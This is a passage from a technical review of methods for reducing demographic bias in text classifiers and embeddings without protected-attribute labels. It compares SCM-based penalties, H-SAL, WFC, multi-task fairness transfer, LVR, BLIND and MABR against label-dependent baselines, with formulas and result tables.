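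A method called partial projection, used with warmth and competence words, raised the score from 0.83 to 0.97 for gender, from 0.69 to 0.96 for race and from 0.30 to 0.95 for age. Word pairs chosen for each attribute did only slightly better. But ordinary projection with the same warmth and competence words barely changed the scores, leaving them at 0.83, 0.74 and 0.34. Partial projection also adds one fixed vector to every word, which alone makes the two rankings more alike. The large gains may therefore come more from the projection method than from the psychology behind the words. On a second test, based on analogies, partial projection with warmth and competence words made the scores for gender and age slightly worse, though the researchers caution against reading much into small differences on that test.

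*Social-Group-Agnostic Bias Mitigation via the Stereotype Content Model* (Omrani, Salkhordeh Ziabari and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to language models and again reports results comparable to those of group-specific word pairs. *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings after SCM-based intersectional bias* (2026) applies the approach to combinations of two identities, but only in word vectors, and finds that it largely preserves the relations between words.

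In *A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model*, Ungless, Rafferty and colleagues (2022) debiased BERT before fine-tuning by training it to make the embeddings of people's names perpendicular to those of words for warmth, coldness, competence and incompetence. A second loss kept the embeddings close to their original values.

Before debiasing, BERT associated European American names with warmth and African American names with coldness, with an effect size of 0.77. Debiasing changed this to −0.12. The corresponding effect size for competence went from 0.67 to −0.18. The debiasing data didn't include the test names, so the change extended to names BERT hadn't seen during debiasing. Accuracy changed little on most of five standard language tasks.

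This method saves developers from listing the stereotypes about each group, but it still needs lists of names for each group. Ungless and colleagues didn't test whether a classifier built on the debiased BERT would make more equal predictions, and they acknowledge that association scores often don't predict this.

### A test on human rights cases

In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) ran that kind of test during fine-tuning. They used LegalBERT, a version of BERT pretrained on legal text, and 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The classifier reads the facts of a case and predicts which of ten articles of law the applicant says the state violated. About 80% of the training cases are too long for LegalBERT, so they kept only the beginning and end of each.

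They added a penalty based on 38 pairs of opposites, such as "honest" and "deceptive" for warmth or "skilled" and "unskilled" for competence:

$$L_{\mathrm{SCM}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(w^+,w^-)\in\mathcal{P}} \max\bigl(0,\; \cos(h(w^+), h(w^-)) + 0.5\bigr).$$

$\mathcal{P}$ is the set of word pairs in the batch, $h(w)$ is the embedding of word $w$ in its context, and the cosine ranges from 1, when two embeddings point in the same direction, to −1, when they point in opposite directions. If "honest" and "deceptive" have a cosine of 0.6, their penalty is 1.1. The penalty reaches zero only when the cosine falls to −0.5, so training pushes the two embeddings apart.

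The researchers trained each version five times with different random seeds. Their first measure was the difference between groups in how often the classifier predicts a violation. Their second was the larger of the between-group differences in true and false positive rates. Before starting, they decided that a drop of at least 0.05 in the first measure would count as a meaningful improvement. They averaged the results over the seven articles with enough test cases.

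| Measure | Ordinary LegalBERT | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Overall performance (macro F1, higher is better) | 0.670 | 0.656 |
| Gender: difference in prediction rates | 0.149 | 0.156 |
| Gender: difference in error rates | 0.216 | 0.193 |
| Ethnicity: difference in prediction rates | 0.119 | 0.117 |
| Ethnicity: difference in error rates | 0.185 | 0.203 |

The penalty didn't consistently improve results. Changing its strength didn't help, and neither did applying it more strongly to cases with more of the listed words. The small drop in performance is within the variation between runs.

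The gender result is little use for comparing men and women, because the team put a case in the protected group if it contained any of 40 gendered words, including "he", "she", "man" and "woman". That group held 931 cases, leaving only 69 without a gendered word. The ethnicity comparison is more useful, with 136 cases that contain words such as "Roma", "Kurdish" or "refugee" and 864 that don't. But a case can contain "refugee" because it concerns asylum law, and such cases may really involve different articles. A second grouping, based on software that recognises the names of ethnic groups, also showed no consistent change.

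### Less faithful explanations

The penalty did affect explanations of the classifier's predictions. El Kacemi and colleagues used SHAP, which estimates how much each token contributed to a prediction. To check an explanation, they kept only the tokens that SHAP ranked highest, masked the rest, and measured how much the predicted probability changed. If the explanation is faithful, the change should be small, because those tokens should be enough to reproduce the prediction.

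| Share of tokens kept | Ordinary LegalBERT | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.129 | 0.160 |
| 5% | 0.128 | 0.170 |
| 10% | 0.128 | 0.180 |

The explanations became less faithful by this measure in all five runs, whichever share the researchers kept. A different explanation method gave results in the same direction. The effect was less consistent with other encoders. It appeared in four of six runs with BERT and RoBERTa, and averaged close to zero for BERT.

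The researchers warn that a text consisting mostly of masked words is unlike the classifier's usual input. In their baseline, keeping 10% of the tokens instead of 1% barely changed the score, although it should make the original prediction much easier to reproduce. The test may therefore depend more on how the model responds to a nearly blank text than on whether SHAP picked the right words.

### What the shuffled pairs show

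To find out whether warmth and competence mattered, the team repeated the experiment with the same words paired at random, so "honest" might be paired with "unskilled", which is not its opposite. The results were nearly the same. The difference in prediction rates for ethnicity stayed at 0.121, and the faithfulness score with 5% of tokens rose from 0.123 to 0.162. Pushing these word pairs apart evidently affects explanations in this way whatever the words mean.

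A regularisation penalty can change a model for reasons other than the one it was added for, so a comparison with ordinary fine-tuning can't show that the stated reason is correct. A better comparison keeps the form and strength of the penalty but replaces its content with something arbitrary. The tests of D-BIAS and Gender-tuning use random masking for this purpose, but DAFair has had no such test.

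El Kacemi and colleagues attribute the less faithful explanations to "contrastive regularisation of any kind", but they tested only one formula with different word pairs, so the control doesn't show that all regularisers have this effect. DAFair's loss makes two similarities equal and LVR's pulls embeddings towards a centre, so either could affect explanations differently.

The team repeated the experiment with word pairs such as "man" and "woman". This didn't reduce the differences in predictions either, and they conclude that conventional debiasing with word pairs fails here. But conventional methods try to make other words, such as "nurse", equally close to "man" and "woman". The penalty in this experiment pushes "man" and "woman" apart, which could make gender easier to read from the embeddings.

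### Why the earlier results looked better

The same difference helps explain why the earlier studies of warmth and competence had better results. Ungless and colleagues penalised the link between people's names and words such as "cold", then measured that link and found it had weakened. The penalty for LegalBERT moves "honest" away from "deceptive" but involves no names or groups, so a model can satisfy it and still associate one ethnic group with dishonesty.

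The earlier studies also measured a different outcome, associations between words, while El Kacemi and colleagues measured predictions about whole cases. The experiments on upstream debiasing showed that a model can score well on word associations and still treat groups differently. So the LegalBERT study is good evidence against this particular penalty, but weaker evidence against using warmth and competence in some other way.

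*Task-Adaptive Debiasing with SCM for Sentiment Analysis* (2025) applies adversarial debiasing more strongly to training texts that contain more words for warmth or competence. This reduced differences in predictions with little loss of accuracy when those words were unrelated to the correct label, but it tended to worsen both accuracy and fairness when they were closely tied to it. That is a serious limitation for sentiment analysis, where words like "friendly" and "incompetent" often show whether a review is positive or negative.

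## Can user profiles or other datasets supply the missing signal?

Besides word lists and group descriptions, user profiles and other datasets can substitute for protected-attribute labels. People who post on a website often describe themselves in a profile, and another dataset may have labels for the same attribute. Methods that use either source don't need anyone to label the task's own examples, but they depend on how well the outside information fits the task's texts.

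### Replacing the label with a profile

H-SAL, from Shao and colleagues' *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, uses user profiles. It adapts SAL (spectral attribute removal), a label-dependent method that Shao, Ziser and Cohen introduced in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (2022). SAL finds the directions in the embeddings that vary most closely with the protected-attribute label and projects them out. Like INLP and RLACE, it edits finished embeddings, but it finds its directions in a single calculation and needs relatively few labels.

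H-SAL puts an embedding of the author's profile in place of the label. For $n$ texts with embeddings $x^{(i)}$ and profile embeddings $h^{(i)}$, it computes the cross-covariance matrix

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x^{(i)} (h^{(i)})^{\top}.$$

If both sets of embeddings average zero, each entry of $\Omega$ shows how one number in the text embedding varies with one number in the profile embedding. A singular value decomposition then ranks directions in the text embeddings by how strongly they vary with the profiles. H-SAL puts the top $k$ directions into a matrix $U_k$ and removes them:

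$$\hat{x} = (I - U_k U_k^{\top})\,x.$$

Suppose four answers have the embeddings (3, 1), (1, 3), (−3, −1) and (−1, −3). The writers of the first two mention a senior job in their profiles, so their profile embedding is 1, while the other two writers have −1. Then $\Omega$ is (2, 2), and H-SAL removes that direction, which moves the answers to (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Each of the two remaining positions holds one answer by a senior writer and one by another writer, so the embeddings no longer show who has a senior job.

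H-SAL is applied after the encoder has been trained, not during fine-tuning. Shao and colleagues took embeddings from a frozen BERT and two generative models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, projected out the directions, and trained a logistic regression classifier on what was left. They didn't fine-tune any of the three models on the task, so their results don't show how H-SAL would work on embeddings from a fine-tuned encoder. Once the directions have been found, the classifier doesn't need profiles for new texts.

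### What the profile and the text must share

H-SAL can remove information about an attribute only if the profile also reflects that attribute. Suppose an answer's wording depends on the author's age and profession, but the profile mentions only the profession. If age and profession are unrelated and affect different directions in the embedding, H-SAL will remove the information about profession but not the information about age. The classifier could then become less accurate without becoming fairer.

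Shao and colleagues also describe a case in which the text, the profile and the attribute are all yes-or-no variables, and the text is "yes" exactly when the other two differ. The text may then have zero covariance with both, even if they covary with each other, so $\Omega$ is zero and H-SAL removes nothing. This is less of a concern because two yes-or-no variables with zero covariance are independent, so the text alone carries no information about the attribute.

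The researchers prove a partial guarantee for suitably rescaled embeddings. Let $\rho_{XH}$ be the strongest correlation between text and profile, $\rho_{HZ}$ the strongest between profile and attribute, and $c$ the cosine of the angle between the two profile directions involved. Under simple conditions on the signs, the strongest correlation between text and attribute satisfies

$$\rho_{XZ} \geq f(\rho_{XH}, f(\rho_{HZ}, c)), \qquad f(a,b) = \max\left\{0,\; ab - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\right\}.$$

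The proof gives the same lower bound for the correlation between the attribute and the first direction H-SAL removes. If both correlations are 0.9 and the profile directions coincide, the bound is 0.62. If both correlations are 0.7, the bound is zero.

The bound $f$ is positive only when $a^2 + b^2$ exceeds 1. On one of the sites the team studied, a probe predicted gender from BERT's profile embeddings with 74% accuracy, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.5. The correlation between text and profile would have to exceed about 0.87 for the bound to be positive. Even a high bound would not limit how much information about the attribute remains in other directions.

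### The Stack Exchange benchmark

To compare H-SAL with SAL, the team needed texts with both profiles and attribute labels. They built a benchmark from four communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites: StackOverflow (programming), Mathematics, SuperUser (computer use) and English. The classifier reads a question's title and one answer, and predicts whether the answer is helpful, meaning that its score from users' votes is above a threshold. Half the answers are helpful by this measure, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

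The benchmark has five attributes:

- Gender, guessed by matching names to lists of baby names from England and Wales.
- Country, taken from the location users give and limited to the five most common countries in each community.
- Display name, sorted into five clusters of similar names.
- Reputation, the site's score for how much the community has approved of a user's past posts, split into high and low.
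- Engagement, a measure of how active the user is, also split into high and low.

Reputation and engagement measure status on the site and are not protected attributes in the usual sense. Reputation is also linked to the task, because users earn it partly through votes on their answers, and those votes determine which answers count as helpful.

No user appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, so a classifier can't score well by recognising individuals, which may have happened with age on PAN16. Between 89% and 92% of candidate users had a usable profile, and the benchmark leaves out the rest. People who write no profile may differ from those who do, so it is unclear how well the directions would work for them.

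For each class, helpful and unhelpful answers, the team calculated every group's true positive rate (TPR) and doubled the standard deviation of those rates. With two groups, this equals the difference between their rates. The team then took the root mean square of the two classes' results to get a single TPR gap.

### Large gains for country, none for gender

The table shows StackOverflow results averaged over the three models. H-SAL removed 50 directions, and the control removed 50 random directions.

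| Attribute | Gap, no debiasing | Gap, random removal | Gap, SAL | Gap, H-SAL | Accuracy, no debiasing | Accuracy, SAL | Accuracy, H-SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display name | 4.9 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 69.2% | 68.4% | 67.5% |
| Gender | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 56.7% | 56.1% | 54.3% |
| Country | 11.5 | 10.8 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 67.4% | 66.8% | 65.1% |
| Reputation | 8.6 | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 69.2% | 68.4% | 67.5% |
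| Engagement | 7.7 | 6.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 68.6% | 67.5% | 66.6% |

H-SAL reduced the country gap from 11.5 points to 2.0, while SAL, which had the country labels, reduced it to 3.4. With BERT alone, the gap fell from 10.7 to 1.5. Removing random directions had little effect, so the choice of directions matters. Across all four communities and five attributes, H-SAL had a smaller gap than SAL in 13 of 20 comparisons, a larger one in five, and the same one in two.

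It was also less accurate than SAL in all 20. Compared with no debiasing, accuracy fell by 0.7 to 3.9 points. The largest drop was for country on Mathematics, from 61.0% to 57.1%, which removed about a third of the classifier's advantage over guessing (50%). For country on English, H-SAL lowered the gap from 10.1 to 9.4, less than random removal, which lowered it to 9.2.

Shao and colleagues suggest that H-SAL can beat SAL because a country label is a coarse summary, while profiles also mention places, employers and job titles. On Mathematics, they found that the link between text and profile was spread over many directions. But H-SAL also loses more accuracy, possibly because profiles describe people's expertise, which can be a legitimate sign that an answer is helpful.

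For gender on StackOverflow, the gap rose from 0.3 to 1.5 points, almost entirely because Llama's gap rose from 0.0 to 3.4. BERT's gap rose from 0.5 to 0.8, and Mistral's fell slightly. The overall rise could be chance, because the test set has only 854 answers from each gender, and the gap varied by about 1.7 points when the researchers resampled them. H-SAL's improvement for gender on SuperUser, from 11.6 to 10.4, could also be chance, because the gap there varied by about 4.5 points. The real uncertainty is probably larger, since the researchers resampled answers rather than users, and answers by the same person tend to be alike.

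The country result on StackOverflow is much more certain. The 95% intervals were 10.5 to 12.7 without debiasing and 1.5 to 3.5 with H-SAL. SAL's interval of 2.8 to 4.7 overlaps H-SAL's, so H-SAL's lead over SAL is less certain than its improvement over no debiasing.

### Removing equal numbers of directions

In these comparisons, H-SAL removed 50 directions, while SAL removed only about as many as the attribute has groups (two to five). When SAL also removed 50, its country gap on StackOverflow stayed at 3.4, but its display-name gap on SuperUser fell from 4.4 to 2.7, just below H-SAL's 2.9. Excluding gender, H-SAL did better than SAL in ten comparisons and worse in four when SAL removed fewer directions, but better in eight and worse in six when both removed 50.

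This comparison equalizes the number of directions SAL removes but not the information in them, because a label with five groups identifies only a handful of the 50 directions and the rest are arbitrary. The gender results also look wrong. SAL's accuracy on StackOverflow jumped from 56.1% to 65.8% when it removed more directions, with similar jumps on Mathematics and SuperUser. Removing information can help a classifier that overfits, but removing 50 random directions didn't help here, and the paper doesn't explain the jump.

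Limiting H-SAL to five directions makes the comparison fairer. With this limit, H-SAL still had smaller gaps than SAL for display names in all four communities, and each method had the smaller gap for country in two. SAL had the smaller gap for both reputation and engagement in all four communities. On StackOverflow, for example, the reputation gap was 2.1 with H-SAL and 0.2 with SAL. H-SAL therefore needs many more directions to match SAL on these two status attributes, which helps explain why it loses more accuracy.

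H-SAL does have the practical advantage that the same 50 directions serve every attribute, whereas SAL needs a separate calculation for each.

### Carrying a group estimator to another dataset

If there are no profiles, a developer may still have a different dataset with the right labels. Islam, Chen and Cai, in *Fairness without Demographics through Shared Latent Space-Based Debiasing* (2024), train a group estimator on such a source dataset and carry it over to the target dataset, which has none. Their method, SLSD, handles tables of data about people, not text, and the two tables can have different columns. It works like this:

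1. Pair people from the two datasets who had the same kind of outcome, such as a high income. Train one encoder for each dataset so that the embeddings of the pairs are correlated.
2. At the same time, train the estimator to predict gender from the source embeddings.
3. Apply the estimator to the target dataset. Treat its guesses for the more confident half as labels, and train it to give stable answers for the other half when noise is added to their embeddings.
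4. Train the target classifier against an adversary that tries to predict the estimated gender from the classifier's output.

The pairing may be the weak point. Paired people share only their outcome, so the encoders may learn to represent mainly that. If men earn more in the source data, the estimator could then label many high earners as men regardless of their gender. Making predictions independent of those labels would remove some of the information needed to predict income.

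The results fit this concern but don't prove it. On a standard income dataset, with a similar income dataset as the source, the gap between men and women in predicted high incomes fell from 16.4 points to 7.8, but balanced accuracy also fell, from 77.3% to 70.0%. When Islam and colleagues added real gender labels for 1% of the target examples, the gap was 10.3 points and balanced accuracy was 76.3%.

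They also tried two very different domains, with income data as the source and predicting whether defendants would reoffend as the target. The difference between black and white defendants in favourable predictions fell only from 23.5 to 22.1 points.

### A borrowed gender estimator for text

Text makes this kind of transfer simpler because one encoder can read both datasets. Leteno and colleagues use a frozen BERT with two small networks on top. They train one of them to predict gender on a labelled source dataset, then fix its weights. The other learns to predict occupations on BIOS, with the loss

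$$L_{\mathrm{task}} + \beta\, W_1\bigl(p(Z_y, Z_a),\; p(Z_y)\,p(Z_a)\bigr).$$

$Z_y$ and $Z_a$ are the hidden layers of the occupation and gender networks, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ measures how far one distribution must move to become another. Here it compares real pairs, in which both hidden layers come from the same biography, with shuffled pairs from different biographies. If the two layers are independent, shuffling doesn't change the distribution of pairs, so the distance is zero.

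A third network, the critic, estimates this distance by learning to score real pairs higher than shuffled ones. If the scores average 0.30 for real pairs and 0.10 for shuffled pairs, the penalty is $0.2\beta$. Training then adjusts the occupation network to reduce this penalty. The method, Wasserstein Fair Classification (WFC), therefore debiases the layers on top of BERT during training but leaves the encoder unchanged.

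Without the penalty, the TPR gap on BIOS was 14.9 points. With the penalty, it fell to 11.0 when the gender network was trained on 1% of the BIOS labels, and to 11.1 when the network was trained only on another dataset, whether that was 8,640 artificial sentences or 2,700 machine-written descriptions of people. Balanced accuracy stayed at about 82%.

Gender transferred easily in this test. The borrowed networks identified it in 98% of the biographies, which suggests that the pronouns had not been removed. In Hauzenberger and colleagues' experiments, a probe on biographies without names or pronouns reached only about 67%. "She" means the same thing in any English dataset, but weaker signs of gender may not carry over as well. The team tested transfer only for gender because no second dataset with dialect labels was readily available.

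WFC also makes predictions more equal while removing little gender information from the network. A probe could still recover gender from the occupation network about 97% of the time. Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 100 lowered this to 78%, but the TPR gap grew from 11.0 to 12.1 points and occupation accuracy fell by about a point.

### When the source and the target differ

Leteno and colleagues deleted gendered words from the machine-written descriptions to make the datasets less alike. The gender network then averaged only 75% accuracy on BIOS, with large differences between runs. The TPR gap was 13.2 points, so the penalty had lost more than half its benefit.

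Domain adaptation fixed this by adding another penalty while the gender network is trained. The penalty is the Wasserstein distance between the network's hidden layers for source texts and for biographies, so training brings the two sets closer together. This requires the biographies but not their gender labels. At the best strength, accuracy on gender rose to 98% and the TPR gap fell to 11.3. At half or double that strength, the network was still about 96% accurate, but the gap was 12.6 or 12.8, so the strength matters even when the network predicts gender well.

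The test is easier than many real cases because the researchers removed gendered words from the source texts but left them in the biographies. The network recognised gender better in the biographies than in the source texts.

The team also proves a limit on what a poor estimator can achieve. If $I(\hat{Y}, A)$ is the dependence between predictions and true gender, and $\hat{A}$ is the estimated gender, then

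$$I(\hat{Y}, A) \leq I(\hat{Y}, \hat{A}) + 4\,P(A \neq \hat{A}),$$

with distances measured as sums of absolute differences. For two groups of equal size, the left-hand side can't exceed 1. An estimator that is wrong 2% of the time adds 0.08 to the bound. One that is wrong 25% of the time adds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. That is about the error rate of the unadapted network. For an estimator from another dataset, the team replaces the error rate with a bound that grows as the two datasets diverge.

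### Keeping the labels with another party

A developer who borrows a gender estimator for debiasing could also use it to infer people's gender. Kamalaruban, Burrell and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this in *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Adaptation Under Demographic Privacy Constraints*. A compliance officer holds examples with protected-attribute labels, the developer holds the task data, and they exchange only LoRA adapters. The developer never receives the labels or the layer that turns embeddings into gender predictions.

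They tested three ways of using the officer's adapter on photographs of faces, but not on text. Subtracting it from the model gave no clear benefit, and adversarial training helped in some cases. The most consistent method adds a loss meant to keep the task adapter's weights perpendicular to the officer's. But the printed formula penalises the difference between the product of the two sets of weights and the identity matrix, which would align them instead. This may be a misprint, which anyone adapting the method to text would need to check. The set-up also assumes that both parties have similar data, so it doesn't show what happens when the domains differ.

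### Training two tasks together

Aguirre and Dredze (2024), in *Transferring Fairness using Multi-Task Learning with Limited Demographic Information*, don't estimate anyone's group. They fine-tune one encoder on two tasks at once, with a separate classification layer for each. Task A has no protected-attribute labels, but task B does. The loss is essentially

$$L_A + L_B + \lambda\,\epsilon_B,$$

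where $\epsilon_B$ measures how unequally the classifier treats groups on task B. Since both tasks share the encoder, the hope is that changes made to reduce $\epsilon_B$ will also help on task A.

The measure $\epsilon$ is the largest log ratio between any two groups' rates of receiving the same prediction, given the same right answer. It is zero when the rates are equal. The word-counting classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons, a log ratio of about 0.26. It missed 29% of the men and 45.5% of the women, a log ratio of 0.45, so $\epsilon$ is at least 0.45.

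Aguirre and Dredze tested text from three domains, pairing the two tasks in each. They fine-tuned all the weights of BERT-family encoders. The table shows $\epsilon$ on the task without labels, and the last column shows $\epsilon$ on the same task when they used its own labels.

| Task | Attribute | Ordinary fine-tuning | Two tasks, no fairness loss | Two tasks, fairness loss on the other | One task, its own labels |
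|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | Gender | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Medical conditions | Gender | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Hate speech | Race of the group discussed | 1.58 | 1.45 | 0.80 | 1.63 |
| Twitter sentiment | Race, through dialect | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Review sentiment | Gender and age | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Review topic | Gender and age | 1.42 | 1.52 | 0.86 | 1.04 |

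Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the borrowed fairness loss lowered $\epsilon$ on every task and reduced F1, a measure of classification performance, by at most about one point. For deaths in hospital, adding the second task without any fairness loss worked slightly better.

The large improvement on hate speech may be largely due to chance. Because $\epsilon$ depends on the most extreme pair of groups, a small group can determine it. The test set has about 35 posts about Hispanic people, and about 80% of all posts in the set are toxic. If that share holds for this group, the error rate on harmless posts about Hispanic people is calculated from roughly seven posts.

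Training on both tasks at the same time seems to matter. Training the encoder first on the labelled task and then on hate speech gave an $\epsilon$ of 1.42, compared with 0.80 for joint training. This fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuning can undo debiasing. Freezing the encoder after the first stage lowered $\epsilon$ to 0.60, but F1 fell from 70.4% to 63.4%.

They then paired Twitter sentiment with tasks from other domains. Ordinary fine-tuning gave an $\epsilon$ of 0.33 for race. The hate speech task, the only one with labels for race, lowered it to 0.28. Both review tasks, with labels for gender and age, lowered it to 0.23, and predicting deaths in hospital, with labels for gender, lowered it to 0.25. Identifying medical conditions made almost no difference, at 0.32.

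Aguirre and Dredze conclude that the method doesn't depend on similar domains or tasks. But if reviewers' gender and age labels reduce racial differences on Twitter more than race labels do, the encoder probably isn't learning which features of a text reveal race. The fairness loss may act as a general constraint that discourages overfitting, or training on the extra task may help by itself. Aguirre and Dredze don't report these pairings without the fairness loss, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

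The main results also depend on group labels for task A, because the researchers used them to choose among trained models. When they chose models by fairness on task B instead, $\epsilon$ was higher on all four tasks they report, and on two it was higher than with ordinary fine-tuning.

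## Do methods without labels match methods that have them?

The answer depends on the measure. LVR's embeddings retained about as little information about protected attributes as those of methods that had the labels, and often less. The results are weaker for differences in error rates between groups. BLIND reduced these differences much less than the same method did with labels, and DAFair beat label-dependent methods only when labels were scarce. MABR did better than two label-dependent methods, but nobody has tested it against the label-dependent method that did best in BLIND's experiments.

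### LVR against three methods with labels

Masoudian and colleagues compared LVR with two kinds of adversarial training and with ADPMMD, which makes the groups' embeddings overlap. They trained each model three times with BERT and three times with RoBERTa. The table shows leakage in percent for BERT first, then RoBERTa. Chance level is 50% for gender and dialect and 20% for age.

| Method | Has labels? | BIOS, gender | FDCL18, dialect | PAN16, gender | PAN16, age |
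|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, no debiasing | No | 67.3 / 66.2 | 92.9 / 93.2 | 69.6 / 63.6 | 42.3 / 22.7 |
| Adapter, no debiasing | No | 67.0 / 67.3 | 93.3 / 94.0 | 70.7 / 62.8 | 42.4 / 31.9 |
| Adversarial, whole encoder | Yes | 60.8 / 61.6 | 84.4 / 83.6 | 59.8 / 52.0 | 31.3 / 24.1 |
| Adversarial, adapter | Yes | 61.9 / 62.9 | 75.6 / 79.7 | 54.2 / 53.7 | 21.7 / 22.3 |
| ADPMMD | Yes | 65.3 / 64.2 | about 81 / 80 | 67.4 / 60.4 | 36.8 / 27.1 |
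| LVR | No | 59.2 / 55.6 | 66.7 / 77.3 | 54.4 / 51.1 | 21.9 / 20.6 |

LVR had the lowest leakage in six of the eight comparisons and came within 0.2 points of the lowest in the other two. Its lead varied a lot with the encoder. On BIOS it was 1.6 points with BERT and 6.0 with RoBERTa, while on FDCL18 it was 8.9 points with BERT and 2.4 with RoBERTa.

LVR had a small effect on accuracy, which varied by dataset. Compared with an ordinary adapter, it gained about 1.5 points on FDCL18, lost up to half a point on BIOS, and lost 1.1 points on PAN16 with BERT. The adversarial adapter never lost more than 0.3 points, and with BERT on PAN16 it matched LVR's leakage while losing less accuracy. But one LVR model covers both gender and age on PAN16, while the label-dependent methods evidently needed a separate model for each.

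### Was the LVR comparison even?

The researchers ran all three label-dependent methods at a fixed strength of $\lambda = 1$ and LVR at 0.1. These strengths don't have to be equal, since the losses are on different scales, but testing a method at only one strength reveals little about what it can do. With BERT on BIOS, ADPMMD was 84.4% accurate, compared with 84.3% for the ordinary adapter, and lowered leakage by only 1.7 points. Since the penalty didn't reduce accuracy, a stronger one might well have removed more leakage. A better test would run each method at several strengths and compare leakage at the same accuracy.

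Measuring leakage with probes should, if anything, favour adversarial training, because an adversary closely resembles a probe. Shen and colleagues give this resemblance as the reason adversarial training lowered leakage in their experiments when most other methods didn't. LVR did as well as adversarial training without training against an adversary.

But the probes could also make LVR look better than it is. Each was trained for 40 passes, which may be too few if LVR has only moved the embeddings closer together. On BIOS, the classifier still identifies the right occupation from LVR's RoBERTa embeddings 83.8% of the time, so if occupation alone predicts gender with a balanced accuracy above 55.6%, LVR's leakage score must be too low. Masoudian and colleagues don't report how well occupation alone predicts gender.

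The age scores with RoBERTa are also a weak test, because leakage was already close to chance, at 22.7%, after full fine-tuning without any debiasing. Adversarial training raised it slightly.

Masoudian and colleagues measure bias only by leakage, and they neither cite nor test BLIND, JTT or DAFair. They write that, to their knowledge, they are the first to debias arbitrary attributes without labels, although Orgad and Belinkov had already made much the same claim for BLIND.

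### BLIND and the same method with labels

Orgad and Belinkov's experiments are the best evidence on how much the labels help, because their demographics detector is in effect a version of BLIND that uses labels. They trained each model five times. The table again lists BERT's score first and DeBERTa's second.

| Method | Has labels? | Sentiment: accuracy | Sentiment: TPR gap | BIOS: accuracy | BIOS: TPR gap | BIOS: sufficiency |
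|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No | 77.9% / 77.5% | 0.267 / 0.270 | 86.4% / 86.4% | 0.136 / 0.134 | 1.559 / 1.597 |
| INLP | Yes | 75.6% / 63.3% | 0.196 / 0.086 | 85.3% / 85.2% | 0.131 / 0.122 | 1.216 / 1.050 |
| RLACE | Yes | 73.5% / 74.8% | 0.142 / 0.168 | 86.6% / 86.8% | 0.131 / 0.126 | 1.413 / 1.361 |
| FairBatch | Yes | 76.1% / 76.3% | 0.210 / 0.203 | – | – | – |
| Demographics detector | Yes | 76.2% / 76.6% | 0.124 / 0.177 | 83.4% / 82.9% | 0.122 / 0.113 | 0.709 / 0.794 |
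| Success detector (BLIND) | No | 76.1% / 78.2% | 0.240 / 0.243 | 82.6% / 83.5% | 0.137 / 0.123 | 1.097 / 0.906 |

The version with labels had a smaller TPR gap than BLIND in all four comparisons. On sentiment, BLIND reduced the gap about a fifth as much as that version did with BERT, and a little under a third as much with DeBERTa. On BIOS with DeBERTa, it reduced the gap about half as much. BLIND's gap on sentiment was also larger than that of every other method with labels.

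BLIND's best results were on sufficiency. On BIOS with BERT, it didn't shrink the TPR gap, but it lowered the sufficiency score more than INLP or RLACE did, and about half as much as the demographics detector did. This result is not very stable, since BLIND's score had a standard deviation of 0.47 over the five runs, about as large as the improvement.

A classifier that calls every tweet positive has no TPR gap, so INLP's gap of 0.086 on sentiment with DeBERTa, the best in the table, may reflect poor accuracy rather than less bias. The classifiers averaged only 63.3% accuracy on this two-class task, with a standard deviation of 16 points, so some of them were probably close to guessing.

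The labels didn't help on every measure. Orgad and Belinkov also report the precision gap, which is the difference between groups in how often a given prediction is correct. On sentiment with BERT, the demographics detector raised the gap from 0.189 to 0.233. BLIND left it almost unchanged at 0.190, and INLP lowered it to 0.144.

### A word list did better than BLIND on gender

The same experiments also tested scrubbing, which deletes names and gendered words. On BIOS, scrubbing had a smaller TPR gap than BLIND with both BERT (0.123 against 0.137) and DeBERTa (0.107 against 0.123). It also had better sufficiency scores and was two to four points more accurate.

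Orgad and Belinkov group scrubbing with the methods that need demographic information. It does need a list of words that indicate gender, but not labeled biographies. A developer without labels could therefore use it, and on these figures would do better with it than with BLIND. Combining scrubbing with BLIND didn't help with BERT, where the gap was 0.132 and the sufficiency score was 1.070, compared with 0.901 for scrubbing alone. Adding the demographics detector to scrubbing did help, bringing the gap to 0.111 and the sufficiency score to 0.584.

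Scrubbing has no equivalent for the sentiment task, where the attribute is a dialect. BLIND is designed for such cases, but this is where it fell furthest short of the version with labels.

### MABR against INLP and RLACE

Yin and colleagues report better results for MABR, averaged over five runs, but don't say how much the runs varied. Each cell lists BERT's score first.

| Method | Sentiment: accuracy | Sentiment: TPR gap | BIOS: accuracy | BIOS: TPR gap |
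|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 75.3% / 64.7% | 0.198 / 0.088 | 85.7% / 85.1% | 0.131 / 0.123 |
| RLACE | 73.9% / 75.1% | 0.140 / 0.157 | 86.8% / 85.2% | 0.133 / 0.124 |
| MABR | 76.6% / 76.3% | 0.137 / 0.126 | 85.7% / 85.2% | 0.101 / 0.109 |

MABR had the smallest gap in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, INLP again had a very small gap but very low accuracy. On sentiment with BERT, MABR's gap was only 0.003 smaller than RLACE's, and RLACE's gap varied by 0.013 between runs in Orgad and Belinkov's experiments, so their gaps are effectively tied. MABR was nearly three points more accurate there, however. On BIOS with BERT, its lead in gap size was ten times as large.

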